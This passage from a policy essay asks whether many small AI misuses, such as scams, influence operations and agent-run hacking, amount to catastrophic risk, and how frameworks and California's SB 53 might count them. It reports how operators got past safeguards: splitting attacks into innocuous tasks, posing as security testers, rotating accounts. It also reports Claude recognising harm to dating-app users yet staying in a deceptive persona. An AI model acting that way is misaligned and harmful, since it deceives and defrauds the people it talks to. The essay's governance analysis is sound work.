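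Much of the evidence supports the sceptics. Stop News had plenty of content but hardly any audience, and the Iranian comments drew little response. The 220 midterm advertisements cost an average of more than $600,000 each. AI can make a video for very little, so most of that money presumably went on showing the videos to people. Hackenburg and colleagues' results on personalisation also support the sceptics. However, Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier study by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive.

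The argument is weaker if AI can create distribution as well as content. An operator with thousands of automated accounts can have them reply to one another and share the same story, so that it looks popular to real people and to recommendation software. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who exposed its internal research, told Xinhua that operators can keep making small changes to a post until some versions get past moderation. Before AI, people had to write each version.

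Automated accounts still have to attract real readers, and OpenAI's record suggests that most have not. Private conversations are a more serious challenge to the sceptics, because a chatbot that befriends people on a dating app or in a hobby group does not have to compete for attention in a public feed. In Gressel and colleagues' experiment on scams, people trusted an AI more than a human after a week of chatting. An operator could try to use the same technology for political persuasion, but nobody has tested whether that trust would carry over to politics.

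Voters are also going to chatbots on their own. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five people planned to use AI to research a contest on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary, according to Xinhua. Only 1 per cent called AI their most credible source. Campaign groups now offer tools and research on the answers voters get from chatbots and how candidates can influence those answers. If they succeed, a candidate could reach voters through chatbots the voters chose to ask.

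Relying on chatbots for election information could help voters as well as harm them. The chatbots that the Brennan Center tested argued against election conspiracy theories, so a voter who relies on them may see fewer false claims than one who relies on social media. The outcome depends on whether outsiders can plant false information in the sources that models draw on. Anthropic's November rules against networks of websites that do this suggest that the company considers it a realistic threat.

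The sceptics are probably right so far about posts, articles and videos. They have much less evidence about private conversations, because almost nobody outside the companies can see those conversations.

### Why experiments and elections seem to disagree

Experiments measure how much a conversation with a chatbot changes a person's opinions, while threat reports measure how far material spreads. An election result depends on thousands of influences. A chatbot can be very persuasive in an experiment and still have almost no effect on an election because too few voters talk to it.

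But researchers could also miss a real effect. Suppose an operation raised a candidate's support from 50 to 51 per cent among the people it reached. A simple survey comparing them with people it did not reach would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. The two groups together would be roughly as large as the combined sample in all of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The researchers would also need to know whom the operation had reached, which the operators would be trying to hide.

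OpenAI's scale would not fill this gap. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the scale works well for operations that try to go viral and less well for those that don't depend on wide exposure. An operator who used a chatbot to win over 10,000 voters in private could change the result of a close election, since 537 votes in Florida decided the 2000 US presidential election. But nobody would share anything and no newspaper would report it, so the operation would barely register on the scale.

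## Can many small misuses add up to a catastrophe?

Many small misuses can cost people billions of dollars, but a large total is not necessarily a catastrophe. Much depends on how the harms combine. Losses from scams add up. Fake evidence and false stories might instead push public trust past a tipping point, so that people stop believing election results or using a payment system. Harms can also be correlated, as when thousands of criminals start using the same new method in the same week. Correlation is the best reason to treat small-scale misuse as a catastrophic risk, because a copied method can do most of its damage before anyone has time to respond.

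### Adding up the money

Let *H* be the yearly losses to some kind of fraud without AI. Suppose AI multiplies the number of attempts by *a* and the share that succeed by *b*. Banks and potential victims use AI too, and their better defences multiply losses by *c*. Then:

*harm added by AI = (abc − 1) × H*

Total losses are *abc* × *H*, and subtracting *H* removes what criminals would have stolen anyway.

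In an invented example, *H* is $10 billion. AI increases the number of attempts by 50% and each attempt's chance of success by 20%, while defences stay the same. Together, these modest changes multiply losses by 1.8, so AI adds $8 billion. The table shows what happens if defences improve.

| Attempts (*a*) | Success (*b*) | Defences (*c*) | Total losses | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 | $18 billion | $8 billion |
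| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.75 | $13.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | $9 billion | −$1 billion |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | $18 billion | $8 billion |

If better defences halve losses, people lose $1 billion less than they would have without AI. But criminals could undo this by doubling their attempts again, as in the last row.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built a more detailed model of this kind for nine types of cyberattack. They multiplied the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from each successful attack. They estimated that the AI of 2025 raised expected losses for seven of the nine types and lowered them for two, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. No single factor explained the increases.

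Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative. Most of their estimates of AI's effect came from language models simulating experts. Human experts also assessed one type of attack, and they expected a much larger increase than the models did. The two decreases may also be partly an artefact of how the models gave their estimates. People who agree on the formula can still reach very different estimates of the harm.

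To show that small misuses had added up to a catastrophe, researchers would need to know total losses, how much AI had raised attempts and success, and how much it had improved defences. Nobody has measured these for real gangs. The result also depends heavily on the baseline. If *H* were $195.9 billion, the highest official estimate of American fraud losses in 2024, the invented multipliers in the first row would add $157 billion in one year and more than $300 billion over two. The added losses would meet OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions of dollars" only if someone counted the two years together.

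### Ten companies, each below the threshold

If ten AI companies were equally responsible for the $8 billion in the first row, each would account for $0.8 billion, so none would pass $1 billion, even without a single-incident rule. If two of them merged, the new company would account for $1.6 billion, although victims' total losses would be the same.

In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), the philosopher Kasirzadeh criticised the frameworks for overlooking this kind of problem. She focused on Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, which defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model". She argued that a family of models might together exceed the threshold even if each model was below it. The definition also left out indirect causes, such as misinformation that gradually destroys trust in democratic institutions.

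Anthropic has since rewritten that policy, but developers still mostly assess their own models one at a time. Kasirzadeh suggested building simulators to predict what happens when several models interact, but warned that the results might not carry over to the real world. For fraud, a simpler remedy might be to estimate the harm from the whole industry. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) comes close to this. It proposes basing misuse thresholds on expected harm and separating the harm AI adds from the harm that would have happened without it.

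An equal split also makes responsibility look simpler than it is. If scammers who lose an account at one company can move to another, shutting down any one of the ten companies might prevent almost no fraud, even though shutting down all ten would prevent $8 billion of it. Each company could then truthfully claim that it made almost no difference.

### Very small effects on very many people

The philosopher Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that it is a mistake to ignore very small chances and very small effects. Suppose each component of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster on any given day. An engineer would be wrong to ignore that chance, because with many reactors, each containing many such components, it would not take long to run the risk a million times.

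Parfit's best-known example of small effects involves a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. Once all the torturers have pressed their buttons, the victims are in agony. Parfit considered it absurd to conclude that none of the torturers did anything wrong because nobody could notice the effect of any single press. He advised people to ask whether an act belongs to a set of acts that together harm others.

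Four years later, Parfit withdrew part of this argument in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). He no longer thought it necessary to appeal to what a group does together, because the effects of each person's act could explain why it was wrong. The case against ignoring small effects still held, because a tiny harm to each of a thousand people can be a large harm in total.

Parfit's argument applies well to a false post that makes a million people slightly less confident in an election, but less well to a scam, because losing $3,000 is not a tiny harm to the victim. Catastrophic-risk frameworks leave such scams out because they are small compared with the frameworks' thresholds, not because anyone thinks they are harmless. The argument is a good reason to count these losses somewhere, but it doesn't show that they belong in a catastrophic-risk framework rather than a usage policy.

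Parfit's draft also helps with the case of scammers who switch companies. In one of its examples, two people shoot someone at the same moment and either shot would have been enough to kill, so neither shooter alone makes a difference to whether the victim dies. Parfit concluded that in such cases a person should still choose the better act if there is even a slight chance that enough others will do the same, as long as trying does no harm. Stricter safeguards do some harm by inconveniencing honest customers, so a company has a stronger reason to adopt them if its rivals are likely to follow.

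### When trust reaches a tipping point

When harms simply add up, each scam that a company prevents reduces the total by about the same amount. With a tipping point, however, most acts change very little until one more pushes the whole system into a worse state.

Many small frauds could together cause a payment service to fail by driving honest customers away. Imagine a service that handles a million honest payments and 20,000 fraudulent ones, so that about 2 per cent are fraudulent. If half of the honest customers leave because they are afraid of fraud, the share rises to nearly 4 per cent. That gives more customers a reason to leave, and the service could fail even though the amount of fraud never increased.

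Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies similar reasoning to civilisation as a whole. Existential risks threaten human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Most discussion of them concerns what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which one abrupt event, such as the actions of an uncontrollable superintelligence, causes the catastrophe. She contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions and markets until a further shock causes a collapse. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly.

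Her main example is an imagined world in 2040. Fake media have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments can't organise a response because hardly anyone trusts them.

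Small misuses play only a secondary role in this example. Mass unemployment and government surveillance are not diffuse misuse, and an attack on three continents' power grids would count as a catastrophe under any of the frameworks. The example therefore gives more support to the claim that fraud and disinformation could make a society less able to survive a disaster than to the claim that they could cause one alone.

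Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that a crisis can spread quickly, but most economies recovered, so it is weaker evidence for an irreversible collapse. She also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

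Elections are a more specific case. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, work together with little human supervision, and could make a fringe opinion look like a consensus. A thousand strangers independently reaching the same conclusion is some evidence that it is right, but readers can't tell when one operator controls all thousand accounts and the agreement reflects only one person's opinion.

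In the most extreme case Schroeder and colleagues describe, AI swarms spread doubts about courts and electoral commissions until the public accepts a postponed election or the rejection of a genuine result. They present this as a possibility that depends on how social networks and governments behave. They also note that Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content. That operation relied on human labour, and they argue that AI could remove some of its limits.

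To establish a tipping point, researchers would need to see people change what they do, not just report less trust in surveys. People might refuse to accept election results, abandon a payment service or dismiss genuine recordings in court. Researchers would also need to show that the change speeds up past a certain level and continues after the abuse has fallen. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain why such evidence is hard to gather. Gradual harm has no obvious starting event, other influences affect the same people, and researchers have to choose what to measure and for how long. Li and colleagues argue that this difficulty isn't evidence that the harm is absent, but they also don't treat every change in belief as harm.

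Society may also be a long way from any tipping point. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a philosophical blog post, discusses how buffers in a system can absorb individual acts, so that one more is very unlikely to matter. Paper ballots and recounts are buffers for an election, and a bank's reserves are a buffer against fraud. Because of buffers, we can't assume that every fake video brings a country closer to collapse by the same amount. But a society can use up its buffers without noticing.

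Expert opinion doesn't settle the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. The experts estimated a 12.8 per cent chance that false or misleading information would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or damage on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy.

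Saeri and colleagues make clear that these are beliefs, not measured frequencies. The 12.8 per cent is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because they describe the category as falsehoods that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently, and the experts rated disinformation and influence as a separate risk. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, even if society took sensible precautions. Their answers suggest widespread worry, but don't show where trust would break down or how close it is to that point.

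### One method, copied everywhere

Losses that are ordinary on average can become a disaster if they are correlated. Suppose each of 1,000 payment companies has a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million to fraud in any month. Together they lose an average of $100 million a month. If the frauds are unrelated, the chance that 30 or more companies suffer one in the same month is less than one in a million.

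Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same identity check, and each month there is a 1 per cent chance that someone discovers how to fool it with AI and criminals use the trick on every company. The average loss is still $100 million a month, but the companies lose nothing in most months and $10 billion in a bad one. The chance of at least one bad month in a year is about 11 per cent. The formula for added harm would not show this difference because it uses only averages.

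The speed at which criminals copy a method also matters. If ten criminals have a new method and their number doubles every three days, 320 will have it after 15 days and more than 10,000 after 30. A company that takes 30 days to repair its identity check would therefore face about 32 times as many attackers as one that takes 15. AI could make copying faster. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to test many versions of a message and spread the most successful "at machine speed".

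The flood of sexualised images from Grok is a real example of rapid copying. Thousands of strangers could make them without coordinating because they all had the same tool.

Researchers could study correlation more easily than lost trust. They would need to know how many targets share a weakness, how soon unrelated offenders copy a method, and how long the weakness takes to fix. Banks, social networks and AI developers already hold much of this information. Before releasing a model, a developer could also test whether it defeats a widely used safeguard, such as a bank's voice check.

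A shared weakness also helps defenders, because one fix can stop every copy of an attack. X could have stopped most of the Grok images this way, but the developer of an open-weight model could not have.

### Do societies adapt in time?

People change their behaviour as abuse becomes more common. Banks delay suspicious payments, and customers learn to call a relative back before sending money. These changes may be one reason British fraud losses hardly changed between 2021 and 2025. Schroeder and colleagues expect some people to move to smaller online communities or rely more on news outlets that check their facts.

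This is a good objection to any forecast that assumes losses will keep growing at the same rate. But adaptation can do harm that the fraud figures don't include. A cautious bank delays honest payments, and people who protect themselves from deepfakes by distrusting every recording will distrust genuine evidence as well. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may even welcome exposure, because news that a campaign was fake can spread as much confusion as the campaign did.

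Adaptation is least reassuring when a method spreads in days and defenders need weeks to respond. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a committee of companies and researchers, recommends different responses for different speeds: quick containment for frequent harms that spread fast, long-term monitoring for harms that build up slowly, and testing before release for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse. A copied method could need both quick containment and testing before release.

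### Large totals that people accept

Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, yet few people want to ban cars. Smaller harms add up too. In an example from *Reasons and Persons*, a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus delays a thousand other people by two seconds each, for a total of more than half an hour. A critic could reasonably ask why AI-assisted fraud should count as a catastrophe if these totals do not.

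People accept the risks of traffic because cars are useful, and governments still require licences, insurance and safety equipment. Fraud has no comparable benefit, but the models scammers misuse do, and delaying a model's release also affects honest users. A large total of small harms is therefore a good reason to look for safeguards that prevent more harm than they cause, but it isn't enough to justify the measures a developer would take against a biological weapon.

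### How a sum differs from a disaster

The number of people a harm affects can be a misleading guide to how bad it is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 per cent of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, but separately grades the harm to each person as imperceptible, endurable or crushing. Scammers who took $10 from each of 800 million people would steal $8 billion, but few victims would suffer for long. Taking the same total from 80,000 people, at $100,000 each, would ruin many of them.

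There are strong reasons not to treat $8 billion in scattered fraud losses as equivalent to a biological attack. A government can compensate people for even ruinous fraud, perhaps through a charge on banks or AI companies, but it can't bring anyone back to life. An epidemic can also overwhelm hospitals that could handle the same number of unrelated injuries spread over several years.

Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give the sum of many small harms. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* suggests that someone who would inflict a tiny harm on each of a large number of people is, in some cases, liable to be killed in their defence. That would give small harms great moral weight when enough people suffer them. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raises the example of Chernobyl, where many people may have suffered harm too slight to notice, in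 addition to those who died or fell ill.

The objection is weaker against a tipping point. If voters no longer accept election results, the damage is more than the sum of each person's losses, and no government could repair it by paying everyone.

### When many people share the blame

A typical scam may involve a criminal, an AI company, a social network and a bank, and any one of them might have prevented it. This makes it hard to decide how much of the harm to attribute to a model, but it doesn't reduce the total harm. Regulators can respond by giving each company duties that match what it can control.

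Other causes are a bigger problem for claims that AI misuse erodes trust. Politicians lie, newspapers make mistakes and institutions sometimes deserve to lose public confidence, so researchers may never be able to isolate AI's contribution. When many people copy one method, investigators can at least look for the same tool or broken safeguard in thousands of cases.

The objections are weakest against correlation, both for this reason and because it leaves so little time to adapt. Simple addition is the most certain of the three to occur, but it is more likely to cause serious, continuing harm than a catastrophe. A tipping point could do the most damage, but there is little evidence of where one lies. No known case of copied misuse has come close to catastrophic scale either, but developers and banks could look for the conditions that would allow such a case before it happened.

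## Do AI agents turn many small misuses into one large one?

To some extent they do. An AI agent is a model that works through a long task in many steps with little help, so one person can run a campaign that used to need a large staff. In the biggest AI-run deception documented so far, AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. No known case has come close to causing $1 billion in losses, and in most cases people still made the most important decisions.

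Without agents, the number of victims depends on how many people do the work. A chatbot can write a scammer's messages, but someone still has to find each victim, send the messages, answer the replies and collect the money. Gressel and colleagues found that making contact and building trust can take up most of a scam operation's staff. If an agent can do that work, the operator can add victims without adding staff.

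### Two campaigns in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in a month and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. Claude helped find and break into vulnerable systems and chose which data to take. It also studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote each of them a ransom note.

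Most demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and a few were higher. If all 17 organisations had each paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of California's threshold for a catastrophe. The case is still important because one person did the work of a criminal team.

The second campaign was espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies and succeeded in a handful of cases. The group's software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Espionage is not diffuse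 misuse, but a criminal could organise fraud in the same way.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

### Fraud and influence campaigns in 2026

The closest known case to an automated mass scam is a network of more than 20 dating apps, which Anthropic traced to a studio in China. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. American users paid to keep chatting with them. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages. Matching that volume by hand would have taken about 340 people, each writing 500 messages a day.

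The studio still needed to pay gig workers to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which helped convince sceptical users that the apps were genuine. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers to send. The case is good evidence that AI can hold thousands of deceptive conversations at once, but not that it can steal on the same scale, because Anthropic does not report how much money users lost.

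Influence operations have used similar automation. An operator in Bangladesh used a program to request invented news from Claude in fixed batches and rotated through 29 accounts to avoid detection. The program produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, mostly meant for rural supporters of the Awami League party. Another script scheduled videos on YouTube. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Anthropic found little sign that either operation reached a real audience beyond its own accounts and channels.

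A third operation talked to people privately, so it did not have to attract readers. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had an agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then impersonate him in live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know AI was involved. Experiments suggest that conversations like these change more minds than articles do. But this operation was small, and a human committee approved much of its content.

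Some hacking campaigns in 2026 also targeted many victims in one operation. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft, used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case, a Russian-speaking group found a method that worked and tried slight variations of it on roughly thirty AI companies in four days. Such rapid copying could make small harms dangerous, but here a single group did all of it and did not have to wait for other criminals to learn the method.

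### How much did the AI do alone?

Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 per cent is the share of the work in the espionage campaign that AI did. People were still in charge of the campaign. They chose the targets, authorised the attacks and decided which data to keep.

Anthropic has also described the August extortion case in two ways that suggest very different amounts of autonomy. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months later, Anthropic wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop". Both descriptions could be accurate if Claude carried out every stage while the criminal directed it.

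Claude also made mistakes that limited what it could do alone. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Such mistakes would matter less in a romance scam, where the scammer's life story is invented anyway.

Most criminals who use AI for hacking don't run campaigns like these. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over one year. On 69 per cent of them, users had Claude help develop attack tools, usually malware. Only 6.5 per cent used it to move between systems inside a victim's network, which comes later in an attack and requires decisions as it unfolds. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) similarly finds that attempts to misuse Meta AI for hacking are concentrated in the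 early stages of an attack.

The share of higher-risk accounts may be growing. Guru and colleagues rated 33 per cent of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They included only accounts that Anthropic had enough detail about, so these percentages may not apply to all the hackers it banned.

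Nearly all of this evidence comes from AI companies, as does the evidence Bengio and colleagues cite of AI use in real cyberattacks. Outsiders can sometimes confirm that a break-in happened or a fake website existed, but they can't see the conversations that would show who made each decision. An AI company may also benefit from a dramatic account because it makes the company's model look capable and its investigators look vigilant.

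These doubts apply more to the campaigns of 2025 than to what agents can do now. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* concludes that the best agents can perform complex cyber tasks on their own, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities. The people behind the fraud, influence and hacking campaigns in Anthropic's September report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos models.

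More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm to each victim. Anthropic found that people had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Automation mainly makes attacks cheaper, so criminals can profit from victims they would once have ignored. Suppose a gang runs a scam that takes $3,000 from one target in a hundred, an average of $30 per target. The gang loses money if each target takes $40 of a worker's time, but if an agent cuts that cost to $2, the gang makes $28 per target and has a reason to contact as many people as it can.

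### Why volume counts for hacking but not for deception

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already treats this kind of automation as a concern, but only in hacking. At Tier 1 of its three cyber-risk tiers, a model may give material help with familiar attacks. OpenAI's examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations. At Tier 2, a model removes the bottlenecks that stop a small group from attacking on a larger scale. One example is the ability to "automate and scale the volume of existing cyberattacks".

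A model therefore reaches Tier 2 only if there are many victims and the model replaces the labour or skill that used to limit their number. This is a sensible way to include volume in a capability test, because OpenAI can assess the model before release without predicting how many criminals will use it.

The criteria for Tier 3, which corresponds to the Critical level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, do not include volume. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal. A weaker model that could run a million ordinary attacks would not qualify. GPT-6 Astra became the first model at the Critical level in September 2026 because of its skill. OpenAI reported that, in expert tests, it broke out of a secure browser and took full control of a well-defended operating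 system.

OpenAI has no equivalent of Tier 2 for fraud or persuasion. The August extortion campaign fits Tier 2 well, since one criminal used a model to do a team's work. The dating-app studio also used a model to replace hundreds of workers, but it deceived people instead of breaking into their computers, so no tier describes that use.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to the 2025 framework that covered large-scale scams, identifies outcomes that might be catastrophic but need more research before Meta can measure them. Automated fraud would fit such a category, because researchers have begun developing tests for it. The UK AI Security Institute has built multi-step tests based on romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. These tests can show whether a model helps with a whole crime, not just whether it will write one fraudulent email.

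### Would 400,000 thefts by one agent be a single incident?

California's SB 53 counts only losses from a single incident. In the hypothetical scam that takes $3,000 from each of 400,000 people, that rule is hardest to apply if one agent system deceives them all.

The best argument for counting the thefts as one incident is that they have a common cause. The agent follows the same instructions with every victim, and it can use what it learns from one conversation in the next. If a factory sold a contaminated batch of medicine to 400,000 people, most of us would call that one incident, even if the patients lived in different cities and fell ill over several months. The wording of SB 53 also lends some support, because it describes a model "engaging in conduct" without supervision, and conduct can consist of many acts.

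This reading would also fit the law's purpose. A developer that failed to notice the agent would have made one mistake with a billion-dollar result, which is the kind of failure a safety framework should prevent.

The deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct" from the bill still counts against this reading. The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because a contaminated batch does its damage without further action, while the agent has to deceive each person separately. If a gang hired 340 people to hold the same conversations, few lawyers would call a year of their work a single incident, and there is no obvious reason why replacing them with software should change the number of incidents.

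It may also be unclear what counts as "one agent system". The dating-app network had thousands of personas, many throwaway accounts, and models from more than one developer. A court could treat all of it as one system because one studio controlled it, or treat each app as a separate operation. SB 53 also refers to an incident involving "a frontier model", but an operator could switch to a new model halfway through the year.

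There is a good case for changing the law to count such a campaign as one incident, but as SB 53 stands, the narrower reading seems more likely to prevail.

### If a person gives a little direction

Even if the thefts count as one incident, SB 53 covers them only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. None of the campaigns described above clearly meets that condition as a whole. The spies approved each attack, and the dating-app studio hired workers and wrote the personas' instructions.

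Whether SB 53 applies depends largely on what the person has to supervise. On one reading, supervising the campaign is enough, so the law does not apply if an operator reads a daily report and can stop the agent. On the other reading, someone has to supervise each theft. The law could then still apply, because an operator who never looks at a conversation has no meaningful control over how the agent deceives that victim.

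The table shows how the two readings would treat the invented scam. The times are assumptions.

| What the operator does | Human time per victim | Does SB 53's condition hold if supervising the campaign is enough? | Does it hold if someone must supervise the thefts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends an hour setting up the agent, then only collects the money | Less than a hundredth of a second | Yes | Yes |
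| Reads a report for ten minutes every day | About half a second | Probably not | Yes |
| Spends 20 minutes approving each list of 1,000 targets | 1.2 seconds | No | Probably |
| Has staff approve 100 messages to each victim, at five seconds each | More than eight minutes | No | No |

The second reading puts more weight on the word "meaningful", since half a second per victim is hardly supervision. But SB 53 also lists "intervention" separately, and an operator who changes the agent's instructions every week is intervening in some sense. A court could reasonably decide that SB 53 therefore does not cover the scam. The developer's duties would then depend on whether a criminal had read the daily reports, even if the model and the $1.2 billion loss were the same.

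Evidence for one condition can also weaken the case for the other. A lawyer who wants to show that the thefts were one incident will point to the operator's single plan and continuing control, but that control is also evidence of human supervision. A better argument would be that the shared software connects the thefts and that nobody supervised the software. Only a narrow range of scams would meet both conditions, mainly those in which a person starts the agent and then leaves it alone.

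SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address foreseeable risks. If a developer can foresee that someone will let an agent run a billion-dollar scam unsupervised, its framework must address that risk, even though people directed the agents in the known cases. The facts of a particular case matter more when a developer has to decide whether to report it to the state as a catastrophe that has already happened.

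### A large campaign is easier to find

Putting many small misuses under one operator also helps investigators, because finding that operator may stop everything.

Automated campaigns often leave patterns that people would not. The agency's 70 fake news sites used the same hosting, and on one day they published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. At its busiest, the espionage group sent Claude several requests a second, faster than people could type, and the sustained activity eventually led to the group's detection. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is developing ways to recognise long sequences of autonomous actions, and OpenAI has extended its monitoring of high-risk Astra users to cover more context.

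Early detection could greatly reduce the losses from the invented scam. Suppose the agent takes $3,000 from each of 25,000 new victims every two weeks. The dating apps' personas talked to that many people in a fortnight, but probably far fewer would lose that much money. Losses would not pass $1 billion until the 27th week. If the developer stopped the agent after four weeks, losses would total $150 million. That is still a very large fraud, but the developer would have many chances to find the campaign during the half year it needed to become a catastrophe.

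The dating apps also show the risk of relying on this. No single conversation showed that the persona was part of a paid deception, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users revealed a serious illness, but continued in character. Anthropic often catches accounts like the studio's because they belong to networks that resell access to its models, not because of what the personas write.

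Operators can also hide the pattern. The Bangladeshi operator spread requests across 29 accounts. A French-speaking hacker ran a campaign for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the requests blended in with those of the keys' real owners. The developer of an open-weight model would see no pattern.

Some criminals will run their own campaigns instead of joining a large one. Anyone can download software that runs AI agents through a whole cyberattack, and several of the groups Anthropic caught had used it or something similar. Comparable tools for fraud could let a thousand unrelated operators each run an agent that stole $3,000 from each of 400 people. Victims would still lose $1.2 billion in total, but developers would have a thousand smaller campaigns to find, and none would come near California's threshold.

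## How could a framework cover aggregate harm, and at what cost?

A safety framework could cover aggregate harm by adding up losses over a year, setting lower capability thresholds, or requiring developers to measure abuse after release and act on the results. The best evidence that a rule can reduce scams comes from British banking. Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay many scam victims, and losses to payment scams were about a fifth lower in the following year than in 2023.

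### A threshold on a year's losses

Kasirzadeh criticised the frameworks for overlooking the combined effect of many models, and wants companies either to revise them substantially or to add separate frameworks for the risks they miss. One way to do that is to count the total harm over a year. The first text of New York's RAISE Act came close to this. It had a $1 billion threshold and did not require the harm to come from a single incident, but it also set no time limit.

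A regulator would estimate how much AI adds to fraud each year across the whole industry. If the estimate passed a set limit, every large developer would have to strengthen its safeguards. Because the limit applies to the industry's total, ten companies couldn't avoid the requirement by each staying just below it.

The regulator would need to know how much of each year's losses came from scams that used AI, and how much AI increased those losses. Nobody has reliable figures for either, which is the strongest objection to a yearly threshold. For the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, AI's contribution could be above or below $1 billion depending on the assumptions used, so any developer could dispute a finding that the industry had crossed the threshold.

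People could also dispute the threshold itself. Kasirzadeh warns that companies could push for a number that suits them if there is no rigorous justification for it, and suggests that international groups of economists, ethicists and AI researchers work out the reasons for each figure.

A rough estimate might still be good enough if it led only to mild requirements. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten would be a weak reason to block a release, but a better reason to require developers to investigate and publish what they find.

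### Lower levels for significant harm

Google's Tracked Capability Level for weapons is one precedent. It applies when a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe attacks. Google could write a similar level for fraud, covering a model that lets a few people run deceptions that used to take hundreds of workers. OpenAI's second cyber tier uses much the same test for hacking.

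Google could still release a model to outside users if it reached a tracked level, but Google would first have to assess the risk that remained after its safeguards, and an internal body would have to accept that risk. Google requires a full safety case only at the higher, critical levels.

This option needs much less data than a yearly total would. Google could test whether a model can carry a romance scam from the first message to the request for money, and it wouldn't need to know how much scammers steal worldwide. The UK AI Security Institute has begun to run such tests.

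But almost every capable model might reach such a level immediately. Google could then accept the risk each time because scammers can get the same help from rival models, which its framework allows it to consider. The review would become a formality unless Google also had to meet a fixed standard regardless of what its rivals did, such as catching a certain share of test scammers within a month.

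### Measuring abuse after release

Google's framework also provides for monitoring after release, which can lead the company to update its safeguards and its assessment of the remaining risk. Material changes to a safety case go back to the internal body that approved it. The framework doesn't commit Google to publishing a rate of abuse, and it sets no rate that would require a response.

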